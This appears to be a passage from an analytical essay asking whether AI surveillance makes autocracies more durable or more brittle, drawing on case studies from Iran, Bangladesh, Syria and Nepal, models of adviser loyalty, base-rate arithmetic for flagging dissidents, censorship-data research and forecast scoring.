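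Anastasopoulos and Lian, who argue that AI makes autocracies brittle, emphasise that the cameras neither stopped women from defying the dress code nor kept millions off the streets. They attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence, some of it by foreign Shia militias. If they are right, the regime made up for any doubts about its own troops by bringing in other people rather than machines. Their account explains the uprising, but a brittle regime should also have been likely to fall.

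On the invented figures used earlier, Iran's survival is 2.25 times as likely if AI makes autocracies durable as if it makes them brittle. But ordinary autocracies survive 81 percent of crises, so Iran's survival is only 1.1 times as likely under the durable view as it would be if AI made no difference, which is almost no evidence for the durable view over that possibility.

Both camps also expect AI to make visible challenges rare, but Iran had nationwide protests in 2019, 2022 and 2025. On the same invented figures, an ordinary autocracy would have a crisis in at least three years out of seven about 15 percent of the time, a durable one 3 percent and a brittle one 0.2 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, because the government was still installing much of its surveillance and because the seven years begin with a crisis. Still, Iran's crisis rate fits an ordinary autocracy better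 than it fits either camp's picture of an AI-equipped one.

The Iranian regime's survival may owe more to its revolutionary origins. Sadjadpour (2026), in *Le paradoxe de la puissance iranienne*, argues that revolutionary regimes often come out of such shocks more cohesive and ideologically confident. Mina (2026), in *Survival Is Not Strength*, cautions that surviving the war does not show that the regime has become stronger or more legitimate.

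### Bangladesh, Syria and Nepal

Sheikh Hasina had governed Bangladesh since 2009, and in January 2024 she won another term in an election that the main opposition party boycotted. Her government could intercept phone calls and internet traffic, but there is little sign that it relied on AI. That July, students protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of independence fighters. After a violent crackdown, they demanded Hasina's resignation. The government cut off the internet and imposed a curfew. The UN human rights office later estimated that up to 1,400 people may have died. On 5 August, crowds marched on the capital, the army would not fire on them, and Hasina fled to India.

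Syria's government fell to an armed offensive, not to mass protest. President Bashar al-Assad had survived the uprising of 2011 and the civil war that followed with help from Russia and Iran, and the front lines had barely moved since 2020. His intelligence services relied mainly on informers, interrogation and written files. Rebels attacked on 27 November 2024 and took Aleppo within days. Many soldiers abandoned their posts, Assad's allies did little to save him, and he fled to Moscow on 8 December.

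Nepal is useful only as a contrast, because its government was elected. In September 2025 it blocked most of the large social media platforms, and young people protested against the ban and corruption. Police killed 19 people on 8 September, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day. An interim prime minister then took over to prepare for elections. Oli's quick resignation does not show how quickly a regime that does not depend on elections would give up power.

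| | Iran, 2026 | Bangladesh, 2024 | Syria, 2024 | Nepal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance capacity | High, with facial recognition | Moderate, with little sign of AI | Many informers, little AI | Low |
| Warning | Eleven days of growing protest; earlier uprisings | Several weeks of protest | Little; a frozen war | A few days of anger over the ban |
| Speed | Crushed within about three weeks | Fell in about five weeks | Fell in 11 days | Prime minister resigned in two days |
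| Security forces | Loyal | Police fired, but the army finally would not | Many soldiers deserted | Police fired; the army later restored order |
| Outcome | Regime survived | Regime collapsed | Regime collapsed | Elected government fell |

Hasina and Assad both looked secure a year before they fell. Brittle regimes existed before AI, so the sudden collapse of a government that uses AI would not show that AI caused it.

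*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) argues that young people used smartphones and social media to mobilise the anger that forced out the leaders of Bangladesh and Nepal. Governments can take away that advantage by cutting off the internet, but a shutdown alone does not decide the outcome. Iran and Bangladesh both imposed one, and only Iran's regime survived.

In all three autocracies, the outcome depended on whether the armed forces would fight for the regime. But outsiders usually can't tell how loyal soldiers are until a crisis ends, and soldiers may desert because they already expect the regime to lose. In January, CSIS's *How Will the Trump Administration Respond to Violent Protests in Iran?* described a palpable sense that the Islamic Republic was close to collapse. A retired professor writing for Iran International, an opposition broadcaster based abroad, thought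 it would probably survive. He noted that defections by security forces in other countries have often been sudden and unexpected. To use loyalty as evidence, researchers would need to measure it before the crisis, for example by tracking soldiers' pay and desertions.

### The uprisings that never happen

Any list of crises leaves out the ones that surveillance prevented. This can make regimes look brittle if AI mostly prevents crises they would have survived, or durable if it mostly prevents crises that would have toppled them. The table starts from 20 uprisings, four of them fatal to the regime, and assumes that AI has no effect on how the uprisings it doesn't prevent end.

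| Uprisings that AI prevents | Uprisings left | Collapses | Collapse given crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Half of the survivable ones | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Half of the fatal ones | 18 | 2 | 11% |

In the third row AI seems to have helped the regimes survive uprisings, although it only prevented two of the most dangerous ones.

This could describe Iran, where OSW observed that no coherent political leadership emerged during the protests. If years of surveillance and arrests had removed the people who might have led them, AI may have contributed to the regime's survival before the protests began. But Iran was imprisoning its opponents long before it had facial recognition. The comparison would also include only one successful uprising, the protests in Bangladesh, which did have recognisable student leaders.

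Researchers could reduce this problem by starting with shocks instead of uprisings. They would list events that might set off unrest in any autocracy, such as a currency collapse, a rigged election or the death of a leader, and record whether an uprising followed and how it ended. Shocks that led to no protest would stay in the data. Surveillance cannot prevent a currency from collapsing, so heavily surveilled countries would be less likely to drop out of the sample.

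### What future crises would have to look like

Suppose five autocracies that rely heavily on AI each face a serious crisis. On the invented figures, all five would be nearly 60 times as likely to survive under the durable view as under the brittle one. If three fell, that result would be more than 40 times as likely under the brittle view as under the durable one. But five survivals would be only 1.7 times as likely under the durable view as they would be if AI made no difference, because ordinary autocracies survive most crises too.

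Researchers would need far fewer cases to detect brittleness than durability. They would need about 20 crises in each group of regimes to distinguish a 60 percent chance of collapse from the ordinary 19 percent, but about 240 to distinguish 10 percent from 19 percent. Even 20 crises would take about 50 years to accumulate among ten brittle regimes that each had a 4 percent chance of a crisis per year.

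How regimes survive or fall may therefore reveal more than how many do. The durable view would gain support if heavily surveilled regimes repeatedly detected nationwide movements early, arrested the organisers and ended the movements with little bloodshed, while similar regimes without AI fell or survived only through massacres. The brittle view would gain support if, after years of calm, heavily surveilled regimes fell within days, with leaders who had ignored or never received warnings and soldiers who stopped obeying once the surveillance had visibly failed. More cases like Iran's, in which frequent uprisings end in mass killing by loyal troops, would suggest that the security forces still matter far more than AI.

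## Do regimes that rely on AI make fewer policy mistakes?

Governments make policy mistakes far more often than they face mass uprisings, so mistakes could provide evidence sooner. People who think AI makes autocracies durable expect it to reduce mistakes, while those who think it makes them brittle expect larger mistakes that last longer. There is good evidence that autocracies exaggerate their economic growth, and that automatic monitors stopped Chinese officials from hiding air pollution. It is much less clear whether AI improves the decisions rulers make with such information.

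### Measuring mistakes

A policy-error rate has three parts: how often a regime makes mistakes, how much each one costs, and how long the regime takes to correct it. If a mistake costs the same amount every year until the government corrects it, then

average yearly loss = mistakes per year × yearly cost of a mistake × years until correction

Suppose a government makes one serious mistake every ten years, and each mistake costs 1 percent of output a year until it is corrected. If the government corrects each mistake after one year, it loses an average of 0.1 percent of output a year. If it takes four years, it loses 0.4 percent. A regime that made half as many mistakes but took four years to correct each one would therefore lose 0.2 percent a year, twice as much as a government that corrected them after one year.

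Regimes with the same average loss can also have very different records. If one state loses 0.1 percent of its output every year through small errors, and another has a 5 percent chance each year of losing 2 percent to a single blunder, both lose 0.1 percent a year on average. But the second state has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting through a ten-year study without a blunder, in which case it would appear to make no mistakes. One blunder would put its measured average at 0.2 percent, twice the first state's, so a ten-year study of the second state alone could not find its true average.

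The second state resembles the regime the brittle camp describes, so a decade of sound policy is weak evidence against that camp. Researchers would have to watch this state for 59 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one blunder. Ten similar states would produce about five blunders in a decade, so studying many countries is better than studying China for longer.

Researchers also have to judge a decision by what was knowable at the time. A policy with a 90 percent chance of raising output by 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of reducing it by 5 percent gains 0.4 percent on average. It is a reasonable gamble even if it fails, but anyone compiling a list of failures would then count it as a mistake. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin concede in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* that almost any disastrous decision can be justified this way. Argentina's generals,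 for instance, had some reason in 1982 to expect a muted British response to their invasion of the Falkland Islands, but Egorov and Sonin still consider the invasion close to an unforced error.

To limit hindsight bias, researchers could judge each decision by forecasts and warnings from before it was made, and include decisions that turned out well. They would also have to decide how to classify a sensible decision based on false reports. If a ruler received false reports because he punishes people who bring bad news, his decision should count as a mistake, since the brittle camp's argument is about what rulers fail to learn. Researchers should therefore judge him by what he could have found out. Before the invasion of Ukraine, for example, Putin ignored military and foreign-policy experts who did not support it, so better advice was available.

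### How bad data can reinforce bad decisions

Farrell and colleagues expect machine learning to make mistakes last longer because its decisions affect the data it learns from. Arrest records, for example, partly reflect where the police look. Software trained on them sends the police back to the same places, and the new arrests go into the next round of training.

Suppose two districts have equal numbers of dissidents, but 60 percent of arrests take place in the first because of old prejudices. If software assigns officers in proportion to past arrests, and arrests depend only on the number of officers, the first district will keep producing 60 percent of them, and the data will not reveal the error. If the software instead assigns officers in proportion to the square of past arrests, the first district's share will rise to 69 percent, then 84, then 96. The government will then know almost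 nothing about the second district, even if people there become angrier.

Few people in an autocracy could safely expose the software's bias, and the officials who could correct it may be biased in the same way. *From Democracies to Autocracies* notes that AI can also obscure who is accountable for a decision, which would make the decision harder to correct.

Chinese officials misled their superiors long before they had machine learning. Local officials could win promotion through fast economic growth, so they manipulated the statistics and neglected debt and pollution. During Xi's antipoverty campaign, some moved villagers into city apartments to improve the figures, and the villagers later fell back into poverty. The feedback argument is that AI would make such errors harder to see.

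A government could weaken this loop even without a free press. If it sent just a tenth of its officers to places chosen at random, their arrests would show that the two districts were alike. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and cited Eddie Yang's tests of censorship software as firmer evidence that biased data can mislead such systems.

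### Do official figures mislead the ruler?

The best evidence that autocracies publish misleading figures comes from satellite pictures of the earth at night. Lights grow brighter as an economy grows, and governments can't easily fake them. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates* (Martinez, 2022) compared changes in night lights with the growth in gross domestic product (GDP) that governments reported. It covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary.

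Martinez found that the same increase in night-time light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a government whose economy grows by 2 percent would report 2.7 percent. After twenty years of this, its economy would appear 15 percent larger than it was.

The gap remained after Martinez allowed for many differences between countries, which makes it less likely that autocracies just produce more output for the same increase in night-time light, perhaps because they have different industries. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates* (Martinez 2017), found a larger gap in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. A country's mix of industries does not change just because an election is coming. Martinez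 explained in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* that the exaggeration is concentrated in investment and government spending. Autocracies avoid inflating their trade figures, which other countries can check.

However, these results concern the figures that governments publish, and rulers may have better ones. Li Keqiang, a former Chinese premier, allegedly admitted that China's GDP figures were unreliable. Lying to the public becomes a policy mistake if the ruler relies on the lie. Rulers sometimes give officials a reason to mislead them. In 1937 the Soviet government executed the officials in charge of a census because it disliked the results, which gave later statisticians a strong reason to report figures it would like.

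Martinez's data end before most autocracies bought modern AI, so they could serve as a baseline. If AI helps central governments catch officials who lie, exaggeration of growth might shrink most in the autocracies that use AI most. This would be hard to detect because estimates of actual growth differ so much. China's official growth figure for 2025 was 5.0 percent. The Bank of Finland's estimate, reported in Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026), was about one percentage point lower. *China's Economy* (2025), by the research consultancy Rhodium Group, put growth at 2.5 to 3 percent.

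US Federal Reserve economists reached a more favourable conclusion about China's official growth figures up to the end of 2024 in *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025). They built an alternative measure of growth from industrial production, retail sales, property data and other countries' exports to China. That measure fell by 5 points between early 2014 and early 2015, while official growth hardly moved, but the two have matched closely since 2020.

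The alternative measure takes its long-run trend from official GDP, so it would probably miss an exaggeration of the same size every year. This weakens the argument, which an advocate of durability might make, that better data explains the improvement. Rhodium Group notes that in December 2025 the Communist Party's main newspaper quoted Xi telling local officials to stop inflating growth to win promotion. He knew about the practice, but the technology available to him had evidently not stopped it.

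### Can sensors bypass officials who lie?

People who think AI makes autocracies durable argue that sensors, payment records and satellites could let rulers check what local officials tell them. The strongest evidence for this comes from air pollution. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happened when Chinese cities switched to automatic monitoring, beginning in 2014 (American Economic Association, *Automating air pollution monitoring*, 2022). Cities switched on different days, so the researchers could look for a jump in reported pollution at each switch, and they made 654 such comparisons. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher.

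The air would not have become dirtier on just those days, so the jump shows how much pollution had gone unreported. If the automatic monitors were accurate, earlier reports had included only about 74 percent of the actual pollution (1 / 1.35). People also began to search online more for face masks and air filters, which suggests they had been spending too little on protection.

This is good evidence that technology can fix data that officials have reason to distort. But the monitors were not AI, and they measured something physical that the central government wanted to know about. Technology is less useful when local officials control the data that goes into it. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. Farrell and colleagues describe how officials in Wuhan, where Covid-19 first spread, did not use the system and punished a doctor who raised the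 alarm.

Officials can also misuse a system that works. During the pandemic, smartphone health codes showed green, yellow or red to indicate whether a person could travel. In 2022, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, officials in Henan Province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about a banking scandal. Anyone in Beijing relying on the codes would have mistaken angry depositors for a health risk.

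Even accurate sensors seldom show why people behave as they do. A fall in spending might mean that people have lost their jobs, fear an illness or expect prices to drop. Researchers could therefore compare how AI affects the correction of different kinds of policy mistakes within a single country. If the durable camp is right, AI should help the government correct all of them sooner. If the brittle camp is right, corrections might come sooner for pollution or harvests, but later for policies whose failure the government can discover only through complaints.

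### Why frightened rulers choose worse advisers

Accurate data may still reach a ruler through advisers he chose for their loyalty. Egorov and Sonin argued in *Dictators and Their Viziers* that weak rulers in particular sacrifice competence for loyalty. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, they model how repression makes this worse over time.

In the model, a ruler facing a challenge does not know whether he is vulnerable. He can choose a safe but expensive policy, or a risky one that costs nothing but brings him down if he is vulnerable. His adviser receives a signal about the danger, and a more competent adviser's signal is right more often. An adviser who sees danger can warn the ruler, or he can say that all is well and hope for a reward from the opposition, but the ruler will punish him for lying if the ruler survives.

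Lying is therefore safest for an adviser who is sure the danger is real. If *q* is the probability that the ruler is vulnerable and *θ* is the probability that the signal is right, an adviser who sees danger believes in it with probability

*qθ* / (*qθ* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *θ*))

Suppose *q* is 20 percent. An adviser whose signal is right 95 percent of the time will be 83 percent sure of the danger, while one whose signal is right 75 percent of the time will be only 43 percent sure. The adviser betrays the ruler if the opposition's reward is greater than

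*w* + (*w* + *π*) × (1 − *q*) × (1 − *θ*) / (*qθ*)

where *w* is the wage for loyalty and *π* is the punishment for lying. If the two are equal, the better adviser will betray the ruler for 1.4 times the wage, and the worse one only for 3.7 times. Competent advisers in the model are no less loyal by nature. They just have a better idea of when betrayal will pay.

The table applies the model to these two advisers and to software that never sides with the opposition. It assumes that the opposition's rewards average twice the wage and that small rewards are more common than large ones.

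| Source of advice | Ruler falls | Needless safe policy | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, right 95% of the time | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Adviser, right 75% of the time | 7% | 17% | 24% |
| Software, right 95% of the time | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Software, right 60% of the time | 8% | 32% | 40% |

The worse adviser doubles the number of wrong decisions but makes the ruler safer. On these figures, he prefers the worse adviser if losing power would be more than about six times as bad for him as the safe policy.

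Repression gives a ruler more to lose if he is overthrown. A ruler who executes a defeated rival may face fewer challenges for a while, but he can expect the next winner to execute him. He therefore chooses more loyal and less competent advisers, and makes more mistakes. This decline is not inevitable, because the model also has an outcome in which rulers spare their rivals and can risk appointing competent advisers.

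More policy mistakes therefore don't necessarily raise the risk of collapse, at least at first. Egorov and Sonin expect the harm to come later, when the same advisers fail to warn the ruler about a disastrous war or economic campaign. They note that Putin has given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, and cite research finding that autocrats pursue worse policies towards the end of their rule.

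A ruler who adopts AI late in his tenure might make more mistakes because he has been in power so long, which would complicate any study of AI's effect. In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), Egorov suggests that China avoided this problem for a time by changing its leader every decade, but that it may follow Russia now that Xi has removed presidential term limits. Xi's long rule has coincided with the spread of AI surveillance, so a comparison of Chinese policy before and after AI would partly measure the effect of his time in power.

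Both camps could apply this model to AI. As the third row shows, competent software with no ties to the opposition would be very valuable to a ruler, because he would no longer have to choose between competence and loyalty. The brittle camp could point to the last row. The model assumes that a ruler knows how competent his adviser is, but he might believe that software is right 95 percent of the time when bad data has reduced its accuracy to 60 percent. The people who run the software could also lie about its results.

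Another result of the model supports the view that AI makes autocracies brittle. Among rulers who repress their rivals, those whose repression works better choose less competent advisers, because unchallenged power is worth more and they have more to lose. If AI makes repression more effective, it could lead to less public protest but also worse advice for rulers.

### The end of zero-COVID

China's zero-COVID policy, which used lockdowns and mass controls to keep infections close to zero, shows how hard it is to classify a real mistake. Farrell and colleagues, who wrote before the policy ended, thought it had worked well at first. The more contagious Omicron variant then made the policy far more harmful. The government still succeeded by its chosen measure, the number of infections, while lockdowns left people hungry and damaged the economy.

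In October 2022, banners denouncing the surveillance state and the "dictator" appeared on a Beijing bridge. The next month, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using forbidden words. On 7 December, the government announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began.

The correction took almost three years if the policy was a mistake from the first lockdowns, but about nine months if it became one with the Shanghai lockdown of March 2022. The economic data from those months were mixed. Barcelona and colleagues found that retail sales were no higher in late 2022 than before the pandemic, but that factory output had recovered quickly and even the Shanghai lockdown had done it little harm. A leader who cared most about production could have found reasons to continue.

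Anastasopoulos and Lian call the reversal "threshold whiplash". A system set to miss as few infections as possible also confined many healthy people. They had no workable way to appeal, and their anger grew until the government abruptly gave way. Carrozza and colleagues add that opposition to the lockdowns had grown for months despite heavy surveillance and censorship. On this reading, the government either did not notice the anger or could not respond to it in time.

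Someone who thinks AI makes autocracies durable could reply that China's government changed course within weeks of the largest protests, detained some participants and stayed in power. Better information might also have made no difference, because China's leaders may have understood the costs and considered an uncontrolled outbreak worse, until economic strain changed their minds.

The case therefore fits the brittle view slightly better than the durable one, but it is weak evidence about AI, because health codes used fixed cut-offs to sort people into three colours and the decision to keep the policy came from the top. The reports that reached Xi in the summer of 2022 would be better evidence. If they described public anger accurately, he made an error of judgement that better software would not have prevented. But if he was relying on automated summaries of public opinion that showed people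 were content, this would be a clear example of the failure that the brittle view predicts.

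## How accurate are the state's own predictions?

Whether software could have warned Xi about the anger of 2022 depends partly on what he asked it to predict. AI is good at identifying people a security service already knows about. It is much worse at picking unknown dissidents out of the general population, because they are rare and try to hide. A security service can also use AI to forecast events such as unrest and the effects of a policy. AI now forecasts about as well as the best human forecasters on public questions, but a state that censors its citizens and arrests people because of a forecast makes its own predictions less accurate and harder to check.

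### Identifying a known person

Anastasopoulos and Lian recount how the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, who staged a one-man protest in the city in 2019. To identify someone this way, the software only has to match a face on camera with one the police already have.

Even finding known people gets harder as the number of faces grows. The FindFace licence sold to an Iranian buyer covered up to 100 million faces. If such software wrongly matched a stranger once in every million comparisons, a search of the full set would return about 100 wrong people. The police could rule out most of them by checking addresses or phone locations, but careless officers would arrest some of the others. Both sides of the debate over durability expect AI to be useful for finding known people, so success at it is almost no evidence for either.

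### Finding unknown dissidents

Suppose a city of a million people contains 100 real threats to the regime. The police buy software that is 99 percent accurate both ways, so it flags 99 percent of the threats and clears 99 percent of everyone else. It finds 99 of the 100 threats. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999 innocents. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1 percent. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

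*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the share of people who are threats, *s* is the share of threats that the software flags, and *f* is the share of innocents that it flags. When threats are rare, even a small *f* produces far more false alarms than true ones. If the city had only ten threats, just 0.1 percent of the alarms would be right. A single accuracy figure hides this, because software that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.99 percent of the people in the original city.

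The police can reduce false positives (innocent people flagged as threats) by flagging only people with very high risk scores, but they then miss more real threats (false negatives). Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. The table shows the same software at four settings, assuming the risk scores of threats and innocents both follow bell curves of equal width.

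| Setting | Threats found, out of 100 | Innocents flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very sensitive | Nearly all | 59,000 | 0.2% |
| 99 percent accurate both ways | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Strict | 90 | 370 | 19% |
| Very strict | 50 | 2 | 97% |

On these assumptions, a regime willing to miss half of its opponents would hardly ever flag an innocent person, so the dilemma is milder than it looks from the 1 percent figure. But real scores are unlikely to follow a bell curve that far from the average. A city of a million would surely have more than two harmless people who look just like dissidents, such as lawyers, journalists and the cousins of exiles. A strict setting would also tend to miss the most careful organisers, who may be the ones the regime most needs to find.

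How much false alarms matter depends on what the police do with them. At the staffing levels of the East German Stasi, a city of a million would have about 6,000 secret police, who could investigate 10,098 alarms at fewer than two each. But a regime that needs so many officers has not made the savings that the durable camp expects from AI. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, cites leaked material describing how human analysts review alerts from the systems that China exports and adjust the software's sensitivity. He finds it unclear whether AI has cut China's spending on domestic security, which one Taiwanese estimate put above its military spending in 2019.

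### Would a second test solve the problem?

The police can make their alarms more reliable by combining tests, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they argue that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. Suppose the alarms above came from phone records, and the police then test the bank records of everyone flagged. If the second test is also 99 percent accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it will flag 98 of the 99 real threats and about 100 of the 9,999 innocents, so about half of the remaining alarms will be right. A third such test would raise that share to about 99 percent.

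The two tests may not err independently. A lawyer who defends strikers phones the same people as a strike organiser and may receive money from them, so her phone and bank records would both look suspicious. If 10 percent of the innocent people who failed the phone test also failed the bank test, 1,000 would still be flagged, and only 9 percent of all those flagged would be real threats. If 30 percent failed both, the figure would be 3 percent. The tests may also miss the same threats, since an organiser who leaves his phone at home probably pays in cash.

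Tests that rely on digital traces of the same friendships and journeys are therefore unlikely to be fully independent. An interview or an informer's report would provide different information, but an officer who has seen the risk score, and who would be punished for releasing a real plotter, has good reason to confirm it. A second test probably raises the share of correct alarms a lot, but not to anywhere near 50 percent.

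### How repression spoils the training data

The calculations above take the software's accuracy as given, but repression can lower it by leaving the software few examples of dissent to learn from. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this with censorship software, which uses examples of acceptable and forbidden posts to learn what to remove.

According to Farrell, the 2023 version of the study used 10 million posts that Yang collected from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. Yang scored the posts' political sensitivity with a model built by a Chinese social media company, which let him approximate Chinese censors' methods. He then tested how accurately AI could censor when its training data was produced under more or less repression.

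*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (Yang 2025), the latest version of the paper, finds that accuracy falls as repression rises, especially during political crises. The abstract of the earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), explains that people reveal what they really think in a crisis. The newer version is forthcoming in the American Journal of Political Science, according to Purdue University, where Yang works.

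Giving the software more censored posts hardly helped. More data reduces random error but cannot make up for what is systematically missing. If nobody on Weibo dares to call for a leader's resignation, a sample of Weibo posts ten times as large will still contain no such calls.

Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors did not control. Those users discussed similar subjects in words that people on Weibo avoided. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, therefore argue that democracies supply valuable data to repressive AI. Law thinks the benefit is limited, because people inside China use slang and coded language that rarely appears abroad. Both claims can be true, since foreign posts could improve the software without making up for everything that censorship removes.

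This experiment is the best evidence for the brittle camp's claim that AI works worst when a ruler needs it most. However, it measured censorship, not forecasts of unrest, and software that misses many posts in a crisis may still delete enough to slow a protest. The 2023 tests also came before today's language models, which learn from text from all over the world. A regime that builds its censorship on such a model probably gets much of the benefit of foreign data automatically.

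But those models also absorb propaganda. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that state-controlled media can shape what the models write by influencing their training data. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) notes that Baidu Baike, a government-backed Chinese encyclopedia, has more than 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia. When asked why Mao Zedong was a great leader, ChatGPT praised him more in Chinese than in English. A ruler who asks a language model about the public mood may therefore get back some of his own propaganda.

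Commercial censorship software seems better at sorting people and subjects than at reproducing human judgement. In *How Automated Censorship Works in China*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) tested a system from a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users and categorising information on a large scale. Human censors also make mistakes, so the difference does not prove that the software was wrong.

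Those who argue that AI makes autocracies brittle concede that censorship software is effective once censors know which words to look for. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi and Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality. Law describes a WeChat user who joked about the conversation in a message to a colleague. The message vanished from the user's phone, and the colleague never received it.

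### How to score a forecast

Anastasopoulos and Lian use "calibration" to mean deciding how high a risk score must be to trigger an alarm. But in forecasting, a forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 20 percent chance happen 20 percent of the time.

A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. If unrest breaks out in two of a country's ten provinces every year, an analyst who always gives every province a 20 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, but the police won't know where to go. The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling risky places from safe ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

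Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The table compares three analysts in a year when two of the ten provinces had unrest.

| Analyst | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 70% in the two provinces that had unrest, 5% elsewhere | 0.02 |
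| Uses only the average | 20% everywhere | 0.16 |
| Tells the ruler that all is well | 0% everywhere | 0.20 |

An official who flatters the regime by always predicting calm scores only slightly worse than an analyst who forecasts the average rate of unrest, and the gap shrinks as unrest becomes rarer. If one province in a hundred has unrest, forecasting 0 percent everywhere scores 0.0100, slightly worse than the 0.0099 for forecasting 1 percent everywhere. A security service that always predicted calm could therefore have an excellent record until the day the regime fell. To judge a state's forecasts, researchers would have to compare them with the historical average and separately examine what the service predicted before the few events that mattered.

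### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Suppose software gives ten towns an 80 percent chance of protest. The police detain likely organisers in all ten, and nobody protests. Each forecast would get a Brier score of 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 it would get for a 50 percent guess. The result would have been the same if the software had picked ten quiet towns at random, so it can't confirm a police chief's claim that the software was right and the arrests worked.

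Retraining the software on these results could make it worse. If the police record the ten towns as places where no protest happened, the software will rate similar towns as lower risk, even if its warnings were correct. If they record the arrests as confirmed threats, it will rate similar towns as higher risk, even if everyone they detained was harmless. Confessions would not prove the warnings correct, because frightened prisoners confess to things they have not done.

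A ruler could test the forecasts fairly by choosing some of the towns at random, say five, and telling the police to hold back there. If the forecasts were right, about four of the five would have protests, but if the true risk was 10 percent, probably no more than one would. A ruler might risk this with wage protests but surely not with a suspected coup, so he would learn less about how well the software predicts the more serious threats.

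Citizens also change their behaviour once they know what the police are looking for. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Protesters in Hong Kong, for example, used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers to defeat cameras. Suppose software flags everyone in a chat group used by 90 of a city's 100 organisers, and 80 of them leave when the police start making arrests there. A test on last year's data would still show the software catching 90 percent of organisers, although it now catches 10 percent.

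However, organisers who evade surveillance by giving up their phones and chat groups will find it harder to bring out a crowd, so surveillance may still help the regime even when the data it collects no longer predict anything. A fall in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of brittleness than it first appears.

### The KGB's search for a nuclear attack

The Soviet Union ran a forecasting system on biased reports decades before modern AI. In 1981 the KGB, its main security and intelligence service, began looking for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The KGB told its officers in London to watch for signs such as lights on late at night in government buildings and unusual activity at blood donation centres.

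Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They sent alarming reports anyway because Moscow had asked for them. The reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more.

The KGB also had a computer model. A 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, describes how the model combined about 40,000 pieces of data to compare Soviet and American power. It set the United States at 100. The KGB thought the Soviet Union would be safe with a score of at least 60, but by 1984 its score had fallen to about 45. Despite its apparent precision, the score could not show whether the assumptions behind it were right.

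RYAN fits the brittle camp's argument that officials report whatever their superiors reward, although here they exaggerated a threat instead of hiding trouble. The case is weaker evidence that leaders trust such systems blindly. The Soviet leadership never attacked, though RYAN might have seemed to justify it, and historians still disagree about how frightened the leadership was, even during a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. The forecasts were also hard to test, because when no Western attack came, an officer who believed in them could say that Soviet vigilance had deterred it. Outsiders know about the programme only because of Gordievsky and the later release of secret documents, and they may learn about today's systems only in similar ways.

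### Can AI forecast well enough?

Today's rulers have software that can read the world's newspapers and make its own forecasts, which Soviet analysts did not. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, still had a better Brier score than OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (0.081 versus 0.101). By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

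*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports another contest, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The last gap could easily have been chance. The four best individual forecasters were still human.

This weakens any version of the brittle view that assumes the software isn't good enough. It also lets a ruler check what his security service tells him by putting the same question to several AI systems, including foreign ones. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of top human forecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

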